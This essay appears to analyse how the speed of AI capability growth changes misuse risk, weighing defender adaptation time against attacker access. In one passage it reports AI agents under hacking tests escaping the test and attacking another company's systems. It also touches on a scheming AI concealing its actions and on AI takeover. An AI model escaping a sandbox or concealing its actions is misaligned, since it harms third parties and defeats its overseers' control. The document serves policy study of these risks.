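# How the speed of AI capability growth changes the risk of AI-enabled misuse

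## What takeoff speed means and which misuse risks it could change

In AI research, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Researchers have argued about the likely speed for well over a decade, mostly because they worried about an AI escaping its makers' control. The speed also matters for a more ordinary risk, that people will deliberately use AI to steal, extort, spy or sabotage. Many who expect AI to improve gradually infer that society will have time to defend itself against such people. Others expect the same but conclude the opposite, because gradual improvement gives attackers years of practice with strong tools and gives more of them access. Both inferences depend on what "gradual" means, and people use the word for several different claims.

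### Definitions of takeoff

In a 2014 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord define takeoff as the period from when AI first comes near human level to when it far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas (or, alternatively, does almost all economically productive work). They call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

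In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave a reason to expect a gradual takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that even this version would transform the world. To make the disagreement testable, he defined takeoff speed by economic growth rather than intelligence. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he called takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the test would be trivial, because in a growing economy any one-year doubling falls within a four-year interval in which the economy at least doubles.

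Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even in this "slow" takeoff, the world economy would grow faster than it ever has. Although Christiano argues for a slow takeoff, he still gives a fast one about one chance in three, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario project, objects to measuring takeoff by GDP. A new technology raises output noticeably only after it becomes cheap and firms adopt it and reorganise around it. A political or military seizure of power might need only a few very capable systems, even if they were very expensive to run. He draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient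 trend, and growth did not clearly speed up until around 1850. He would rather define a slow takeoff by the features that make slowness valuable, such as small failures that give warning before large ones, and capability spread over many projects.

His objection applies even more strongly to crime, because one person can use AI to commit fraud, while world output shifts when millions of firms change how they work. AI-enabled crime could therefore become serious while the world economy still grows at 3% a year.

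### Timeline, speed, discontinuity and diffusion

Takeoff speed is one of four things that writers on AI often run together:

- The timeline is how long from now until a given level of AI arrives.
- The speed of growth is how fast ability rises after that.
- A discontinuity is a jump in ability well above what the earlier trend implied.
- The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date) and its wide availability. Wide availability usually comes through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

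Each of these can change while the others stay the same. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats continuity as a measure of surprise. Ability that doubles every month and then every week is growing extremely fast, but its growth is continuous if it follows a pattern that people could have extrapolated. Timelines and speed can also vary separately. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, long assumed that "slow" meant longer in calendar time, and expects policymakers to make the same mistake. Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff might even finish sooner, because AI would be speeding up AI research throughout, not only near the end. Raemon would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

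For misuse by criminals, the diffusion lag usually matters most. Suppose a fraud ring that can use only downloadable models wants one that converses fluently in forty languages. If capability jumps, a frontier model might acquire the skill overnight in January 2027. But if the developer sells it only to vetted customers and no open-weight model matches it for three years, the ring doesn't get its tool until January 2030. Now suppose capability grows gradually, and a frontier model reaches the same level a year later, in January 2028. If an open-weight equivalent follows within six months, the ring has its tool by July 2028, eighteen months earlier than in the first scenario despite the slower growth.

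The ring gets access at *t* + *L*, where *t* is the date the frontier reaches the capability and *L* is the lag. The formula does not include how fast the frontier advances after *t*. For any capability that frontier models already have, *t* is in the past, so only *L* can still change.

Growth speed does affect what defenders can use by the time the ring gets its tool. If the frontier improves at a steady rate *g* and the ring gets its tool after a lag *L*, the frontier is then *g* × *L* ahead of that tool. With the same lag, faster growth gives a bank that uses frontier models a larger edge, but doesn't help a bank that still runs its old defences. If an offender gets past a developer's safeguards and uses the frontier model itself, *L* is close to zero and the gap nearly disappears.

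### Does a slow takeoff bring misuse sooner?

Christiano says that a slow takeoff, despite its name, means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because the main disagreement is about what happens before superintelligent AI exists. Weaker systems matter little in a fast takeoff until the strong one appears, but in a slow takeoff, very powerful AI has already transformed the world by the time incredibly powerful AI emerges.

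Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects a sudden takeoff, called this phrasing disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come *later*, counted from today. The effects come "sooner" only relative to the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides disagree about when that is. On the graph that Yudkowsky considers correct, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast curve peaks, and peaks later.

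Each is right about a different comparison, as some invented dates show. Suppose first that far-superhuman AI arrives in 2040 regardless of takeoff speed. Near-human systems are in wide use from 2030 if takeoff is gradual and from 2039 if it is fast, so serious misuse can begin nine years earlier in the gradual case. Now suppose instead that near-human AI arrives in 2030 regardless, and far-superhuman AI follows in either 2031 or 2040. Serious misuse can then begin in the same year either way. Gradual takeoff therefore brings earlier misuse if the arrival date of far-superhuman AI is fixed, but not if the arrival date of near-human AI is fixed. In both comparisons, though, gradual takeoff gives people ten years with strong but not superhuman AI, instead of one.

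Defenders can use those years too. This is the idea behind what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the period between knowing that a dangerous capability is coming and its wide availability. But *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI that is capable but not yet superhuman would itself bring massive economic and technological change during those years, and that today's work on institutions and policy might be irrelevant by the time it matters.

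Yudkowsky also argues that smooth progress in a technology need not produce smooth effects, because some uses have thresholds. A system that conceals 95% of what it does is much less useful to a schemer than one that conceals everything. The same applies to misuse, where a tool that handles nineteen of the twenty steps in a crime may be of little use to someone who cannot do the twentieth. A small improvement that lets the tool do that last step then makes a large difference. Even a gradual takeoff could therefore bring sudden rises in particular kinds of crime.

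### Misuse, takeover and three kinds of actor

Misuse is harm that people intentionally cause with AI. In an AI takeover, an AI system gains power against its operators' wishes. If a company has an AI agent test the company's network and the agent breaks into someone else's, the harm isn't misuse because no person intended it. A political faction that uses obedient AI to seize a government is misusing AI, even if the result resembles an AI takeover.

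Most early writing on takeoff speed was about AI takeover, so its conclusions may not all apply to misuse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff partly because safety researchers would understand the threat better and growing public concern might bring in hundreds of times as much work. Both would help against criminals too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to give competitors time to catch up, so many parties would have strong AI and no single system could dominate. For misuse, this is a mixed blessing at best, because criminals would have more suppliers to choose from. CeSIA sees potential for misuse whether power over AI is concentrated or spread out.

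The people who misuse AI also differ a good deal among themselves. A rough division:

| | Money | Skill | Access to frontier models | What deters them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual offenders | Little: a subscription or a home computer | Mostly low, with a few experts | Ordinary accounts with safeguards; otherwise open-weight models | Effort, refusals by the model, fear of arrest |
| Organised crime | Proceeds of earlier crimes | Hired as needed | Illicit accounts; open-weight models on rented machines | Falling profits, frozen payments, arrest where police can reach |
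| States | Public budgets | Standing teams of specialists | Domestic developers, purchase through fronts, theft of model parameters | Retaliation, sanctions, public exposure |

Individuals face the full diffusion lag. Faster progress at the frontier does little for them until a developer releases the more capable model or a safeguard fails. After that it may help them a great deal, because AI supplies the skill they lack. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more someone achieves with AI than with the other tools available. Organised groups can spend money to shorten the lag, but they have to earn it back, so a gang whose current fraud works well has little reason to pay for something better.

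A state with AI developers on its territory may face no lag, since its agencies could use a model before the public does. A very fast takeoff would probably change misuse by states first. Kokotajlo's point about cost also applies, since an intelligence service could afford a system that costs a million dollars a day to run but a petty thief could not. The categories overlap because some governments shelter or hire criminal groups, though such a group may have a state's protection without access to its best models.

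### How fast AI is improving now

On public measures, general capability is growing quickly and fairly steadily. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 trend page shows a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its page on OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, from the same month gives that model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The nonprofit METR measures time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In January, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but a correction in March lowered recent values by up to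 a fifth. By May, it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements beyond 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. When METR changed its tasks and test infrastructure in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Some doublings are also easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

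METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential gains in some capabilities and weakness on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This difference matters for misuse because many cybercrimes have outcomes that a machine can check, such as whether a payment arrived. AI will probably improve faster at those parts of a crime than at choosing a victim wisely.

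Whether takeoff has begun depends partly on the definition. World output has not doubled in four years, so Christiano's test does not give a result yet. People who judge takeoff by ability argue that AI already beats most humans in some fields and is speeding up programming and mathematics, though it falls short in other fields. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, "near human level" no longer refers to a specific date.

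They also disagree about the evidence. In November METR reported on internal data it had inspected at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), capabilities on well-defined tasks have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but that estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees this as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, may be less than a year away. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, answers that in real work, data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the benchmark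 trends project, and that the gap is widening every month.

Even if METR's estimate is right, it is less relevant to crime than to AI research. Zvi concedes that public models alone would support a single jump in capability, at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The case for a general acceleration depends on unreleased models, which a fraud ring cannot download, though a state that stole or commandeered one could use it before its release.

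## The argument that gradual growth gives defenders time

People who expect gradual growth to protect society against AI-enabled crime take most of their reasoning from an older debate about how to keep control of AI itself. Some of that reasoning applies to crime better than the rest.

### Where the argument comes from

Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff because researchers would see the threat more clearly, many more people would work on it, and no single system would dominate. They thought the clearer view alone could make safety work several times more valuable, and that public support might match that for work on climate change. But they were unsure whether having many developers would be good overall.

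In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline to AGI and a slow takeoff. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI of roughly human-level ability across the board. He argued that if it arrives soon, developers can coordinate more easily and there is less "compute overhang", meaning spare computing power that could turn a new method into a sudden jump in capability. A slow takeoff then gives people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

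*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt by two outsiders to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, including why a month during takeoff might be more valuable than a month before it. During takeoff, researchers would have powerful systems to test. Legislators, who mostly react to events, would have concrete developments to respond to. Ordinary people would learn from daily use what AI can do and how to counter its bad effects. The same reasoning favours releasing strong systems step by step, because if one company holds a system back and another releases something similar later, the public faces a larger jump.

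Gradual growth may improve understanding of misuse even more than understanding of how to control AI, because criminals already use today's systems and defenders can study what they do. Extra effort also helps, but much more of it has to happen outside AI companies. A few developers could build a reliable method of controlling AI into their models, whereas thousands of banks would have to adopt a reliable method of stopping AI-assisted fraud, and some would put it off.

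Having several developers also helps criminals by giving them more suppliers. The two outsiders accept that powerful models would spread more widely, but suggest that if takeoff comes early, the leading developers will still be mostly today's Western companies, which may find it easier to coordinate. Such coordination would do little to stop criminals if even one capable developer published its model's parameters, because all of them could then use the model. Releasing models to the public step by step also gives criminals access to them.

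Cotton-Barratt and Ord would push for a slow takeoff but direct today's research at a fast one, because little other work would get done in a fast takeoff. The same reasoning applies to misuse. If a hospital would secure its computers anyway during a slow takeoff, persuading it to do so now matters most in a fast one.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to misuse, the argument runs roughly as follows:

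1. People recognise a dangerous capability before most offenders can use it.
2. Someone has both the duty and the money to respond.
3. They can build a defence in the time available.
4. The defence reaches the weakest systems as well as the best-run ones.
5. The next model does not make the defence useless.

Therefore, gradual growth leaves society safer from misuse than fast growth would.

A complete defence needs all five premises to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three. A partial defence is still worth something, so the argument can survive the failure of some premises. But because the conclusion compares two speeds, gradual growth has to make the premises more likely to hold than rapid growth would. For example, slower growth doesn't protect a hospital that will never replace its old computers.

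### The adaptation buffer

How much time defenders have depends on how long a capability takes to spread. Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the best model of the day costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

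Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time, and a government can watch those because few organisations can afford to build them. A fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Most misuse concerns are of this second kind, where the ability stays dangerous after better models appear and becomes cheaper to obtain.

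The buffer begins when tests or trends make it clear that a dangerous capability is coming. A frontier model then acquires the capability, usually behind its developer's safeguards. Costs fall, other developers catch up, and the buffer ends when somebody eventually publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. Until then, defenders know what offenders will soon be able to do.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a while. They can also forecast better, so that the buffer starts earlier. She thought it had already started for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

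Takeoff speed mainly affects how much warning defenders get. If capability grows steadily, forecasters can extrapolate and defenders can start work before any model has the dangerous ability. If capability jumps, defenders have only the time between the first model gaining the ability and the ability spreading more widely. The length of that lag depends more on how quickly costs fall and who publishes what than on takeoff speed.

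For cybersecurity, Toner suggests that governments help infrastructure operators rework their defences, reward companies for building the latest models' capabilities into widely used security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Several of them don't require AI, so defenders can start on those without waiting for better models.

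She also admits that the strategy may fail. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat could leave too little time, for example if somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. This possibility is a problem for the whole argument, because the buffer for that ability would be close to zero even if every new frontier model were only slightly better than the last.

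### What defenders can do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of events that leads from AI to harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. They use "adaptation" to mean anything that reduces the expected damage without changing what developers build or how it spreads. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects.

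A terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid. To avoid the attack, governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders who are already inside a network. To defend against it, operators can use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and share warnings with one another. If the attack succeeds, backup power keeps hospitals running, engineers who have rehearsed a restart restore the grid sooner, and compensation schemes spread the cost.

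How well some measures work depends on the attacker. Prosecution might deter a gang within reach of the police, but it does little against a foreign intelligence service. AI that finds flaws helps only while it finds them faster than the attacker's AI does. A backup generator works no matter who cut the power or how capable their model was. Defenders who expect several generations of better models therefore have a reason to spend more on remedies like backup generators than they would if the threat weren't growing.

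Bernardi and colleagues also mention a case of early action, in which two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on hardening infrastructure before AI that can find software flaws had spread widely. But they point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Will people notice, and will anyone act?

Gradual growth gives more warnings than fast growth, but each one is easier to ignore. The longer AI spreads without a disaster, the more alarmist the warnings sound. This reaction is partly reasonable, because each uneventful year is some evidence that the danger is smaller. Each small improvement in a model may also go unexamined because it doesn't look like the last chance to check for danger. Physicists checked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere before the first test, because afterward would obviously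 have been too late.

Suppose AI pushes up losses from fraud by 3% a month. Losses would rise by 43% in a year and nearly triple in three years, but no single month would look like a crisis. A sudden tripling would probably lead to emergency meetings within a week.

Complacency is a less serious objection for misuse than for AI takeover, because ordinary misuse has victims who complain. A bank sees its fraud losses whether or not its managers believe in AI risk, but it may not see the cause. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's part in a harm is often far less direct and far harder to trace than tobacco's part in disease. People will probably notice mass crime but may misunderstand it. A rare and very large attack could come without any clear warning beforehand.

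In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This wasn't misuse, but the specialists who designed the test had not foreseen the route the agents took. An article in Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* uses the incident to argue that developers now tend to test a system, patch the faults they find and repeat, and that slowing AI down helps only if they spend the time imagining unlikely failures.

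Even when everyone sees the danger, someone has to pay for defenses. If a flaw in a supplier's software lets criminals into a hospital, the hospital and its patients usually bear most of the cost. Slower growth gives lawmakers more time to change who bears the cost, but they have to use it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is not hopeful that they will act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

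In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call for governments to invest in resilience, meaning a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, and explain why governments have done so little. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get help to thousands of organisations that can't defend themselves. The US government isn't known for doing any of this well, so restricting AI companies looks easier, because the executive branch can do it alone. When Kapoor and Narayanan were writing, members of Congress had sent a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks, but no action had followed.

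Governments have a mixed record with other threats. They dealt well with acid rain and badly with climate change, and their response to Covid-19 was not encouraging. An Effective Altruism Forum contributor uses these examples and also raises the worries about complacency and small steps, but still concludes that a slow takeoff is probably safer overall. Small steps make a dangerous change easier to catch, and more people can see which projects are becoming dangerous. But some of the benefit depends on competent institutions or luck.

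For misuse, the argument is weakest where it relies on governments being competent. Slow growth gives a competent ministry more time to act, but it doesn't fix an incompetent one, and it may even remove the shock that would have forced that ministry to act.

### Can the defence arrive in time and keep working?

Gradual growth helps only with defences that would take too long under fast growth but can be finished in the extra time. Suppose fast growth leaves one year between a clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, and gradual growth leaves three. A bank that needs six months to start phoning customers to confirm large payments is ready in either case. A hospital group that needs two years to replace its insecure computers is ready only if growth is gradual. A water company that replaces its control equipment every ten years may be late in both cases.

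Defenders also adopt AI more slowly than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan generally expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. But they point out that an attacker can skip this process. A fraudster can start using a new model the day he gets it, while the bank he steals from may spend months on procurement and testing. In misuse, slow adoption mostly holds back the defenders, even though it is often the reason people expect AI to be manageable.

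The defence also has to reach the systems that need it most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "patch lag" in critical infrastructure, where software can stay unrepaired for years or even decades. Some systems have to run without interruption. Others depend on old software for compatibility, or on software whose maker has gone out of business. In that last case, extra months don't help much because nobody is left to write the repair. The paper contrasts this with frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser, where users get fixes quickly.

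How much these stragglers matter depends on the attacker. If 900 of 1,000 hospitals protect themselves well, a ransomware gang can concentrate on the other hundred. Total harm still falls, though by less than 90%. A state that wants to get into one particular hospital cares only about that hospital's defences. A terrorist who wants to cause a blackout may need only one poorly defended grid operator. Good average protection therefore does much more to reduce ordinary crime than to prevent a rare catastrophe.

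Finally, the argument assumes that the next model won't make the defence useless. Many companies train their staff to spot suspicious emails, but training them to look for clumsy grammar becomes worthless once criminals use a model that writes well. A rule that a second person must approve any access to sensitive files lasts longer, because fluent writing doesn't get around it. Gradual growth extends the life of a defence that works only up to some level of AI capability, because capability takes longer to reach that level. The drawback is that defenders may have to buy several generations of protection, and small organisations may fall behind after the first.

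Kapoor and Narayanan offer a more hopeful precedent. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and many of these tools were free for anyone to download. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became a standard part of defence. AI models add to this tooling. The precedent is good for a software company with a security team but weaker for a school that never ran even the older tools. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as at real risk.

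### Restrict access or build resilience?

If defences can't reach the weakest systems, an alternative is to keep dangerous AI away from the people who would attack them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for keeping it from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, by analogy with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under their proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, and developers would protect their models' parameters from theft. AI companies would also detect and block malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

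They want technologies that favour defenders to spread widely, and they want to restrict those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI often favours attackers in biology and critical infrastructure, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw while the defender has to fix them all. They call it debatable whether to restrict a technology that favours attackers but causes only local harm. Most fraud and much ransomware seem to fall into this last group, so even people who accept the whole strategy could disagree about ordinary cybercrime.

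Toner wrote her post partly in response. She agrees that the danger is real and society isn't ready for it, but she doesn't think anyone can restrict a given capability for long. She says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective as the necessary computers shrank.

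Kapoor and Narayanan add that restriction depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails everywhere at once, and does more damage if society relied on it instead of preparing. They think the gap between the frontier and what the public can use is already a few months at most, shorter than Toner's figure of a couple of years. Restrictions can also hold back defenders. The US government once tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it, but it eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

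Hendrycks and colleagues can answer at least part of this with patch lag, since telling operators to become resilient doesn't protect a system they can't repair. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles, as a case where heavy spending on defence did not overcome the attacker's advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier adjustments were painful too. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

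The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Toner supports delays before companies publish new capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time if governments did it well. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, really want a delay of a year or two.

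The harder disagreement is about what happens after the delay. Suppose a water company will take ten years to replace software that nobody can repair, and governments can hold back the relevant AI for two. Neither strategy protects the company for the other eight years, unless the company can disconnect the vulnerable equipment or run the plant by hand. Toner's approach makes sense if defences can eventually become good enough, because defenders then need only a temporary delay. Otherwise, temporary restrictions only postpone the harm, and permanent ones would have to be as intrusive as Toner fears.

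Whether gradual growth gives defenders time can depend on the threat. In biology, Hendrycks and colleagues fear that cures would lag well behind engineered pathogens. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so governments can intervene at those points whatever information AI provides. A cyberattack involves fewer physical steps, so defenders have fewer places to stop it between the model and the victim.

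### The 2026 calls to slow down

If growth isn't gradual enough, people could try to slow it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "to buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

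The statement does not mention misuse, although "security measures" could cover it. Dawn Song, a signatory who works on AI research at Meta, wrote in a personal comment that frontier AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws, which could enable cyberattacks at scale without safeguards. She added that preparing before a crisis was the prudent path, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

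Altman came closer to the argument about defenders when he said that developers might have to slow down to give society enough time "to harden around these new capability levels", as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Anthropic likewise wanted the ability to slow development "so society can prepare". Neither remark specifies who should harden what, or by when.

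Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He lists the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main risks, but gives two other reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage without anyone intending it. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the lowest level of that international cooperation would be a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons.

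Amodei wants to use most of the time gained for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He may be right about alignment, but his argument doesn't apply to most defences against misuse. A hospital could have replaced its insecure computers in 2023 without learning anything from a powerful model, and it would be safer today.

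Amodei (2026) returned to misuse in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This is true of a model that a company runs on its own computers, but much less true of an open-weight model because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, users can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Judging by that list, all five are aimed at AI developers and none at the organisations that criminals attack.

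Some people doubt that a slowdown is possible. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can control the speed are "just deluding themselves". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that even some who signed the July statement had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

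If slowing the frontier did work, it would delay dangerous capabilities that no model has yet and give defenders more warning of them. Toner's main objection to nonproliferation wouldn't apply, because the slowdown would target the frontier. But it wouldn't remove the capabilities that frontier models already have, or by itself stop other developers from copying them into open-weight models. A bank that uses frontier models against criminals with open-weight ones would also lose some of its lead, unless the open-weight developers slowed down too.

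## The argument that gradual growth gives attackers time and access

Gradual growth gives defenders more years to prepare, but criminals also have strong AI during those years. Someone who thinks those years are the dangerous ones might prefer to get through them quickly, even if defenders would be less prepared.

A preference for speed makes sense for some risks but not for others. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. A family living below a weak dam faces this kind of risk and should move soon. A *step risk* comes from the transition itself, as in surgery, where hurrying the surgeon doesn't help. Misuse is mostly a state risk because each extra year brings more attempts, while losing control of a new kind of AI is closer to a step risk. People who mainly fear misuse and people who mainly fear an AI takeover can therefore disagree about the best speed even if they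 agree on the facts.

### More years of attempts by more people

Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes 13 scenarios in which the way people use AI ruins the future. He thinks misuse becomes the main danger only if two conditions hold. AI has to advance gradually, over years, so that people and organisations remain the main actors for a long time. It also has to obey them well enough that the risk of losing control doesn't overshadow the risk of misuse. This claim is only about which danger is larger. A fast takeoff could make misuse the smaller danger by making an AI takeover more likely, without reducing the risk of misuse.

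Martin's "21st Century Visigoths" scenario is the closest to ordinary fears about attackers. Cheap AI tools for cyberattacks, drones and biological weapons spread to small groups, while protective technology takes too long to develop, test and install. Terrorists attack infrastructure almost continuously. Recruiting skilled people and keeping them committed to mass killing is one of their main difficulties, and persuasive AI helps them do both. In a milder version, small groups can't build the worst weapons, but copied models and cheap drones still let cartels and militias fight national armies on more equal terms. Martin gives the scenario 5 out of 10 for plausibility and 8 out of 10 for severity, but he warns that his scores come from intuition, not rigorous evidence.

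Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), offers a more general reason to fear wide access. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city.

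His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. Motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

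The risk of misuse depends heavily on how many people have access to a dangerous capability. For illustration, suppose one person in ten million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If only 10,000 specialists have the capability, the chance that any of them would use it to cause mass destruction is about one in a thousand. If AI gives it to 500 million people, about 50 of them would use it that way.

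Extra years affect the risk less directly. If all 50 try in the first year and the police catch them, the second year is dangerous only if new people gain access. If some of them fail without getting caught, they can try again with better tools. A gradual takeoff probably brings both new attackers and repeat attempts, because the cost of matching a given capability keeps falling.

Bostrom counts an event as devastating only if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. No plausible wave of ransomware comes close. But far more people are willing to steal than to end civilisation, so theft can become common with much less access. He also describes a vulnerability in which very many people each do slight damage because they benefit from it, and the total is devastating, as in a much worse version of global warming. Mass fraud resembles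 this more than it resembles terrorism, though on a far smaller scale.

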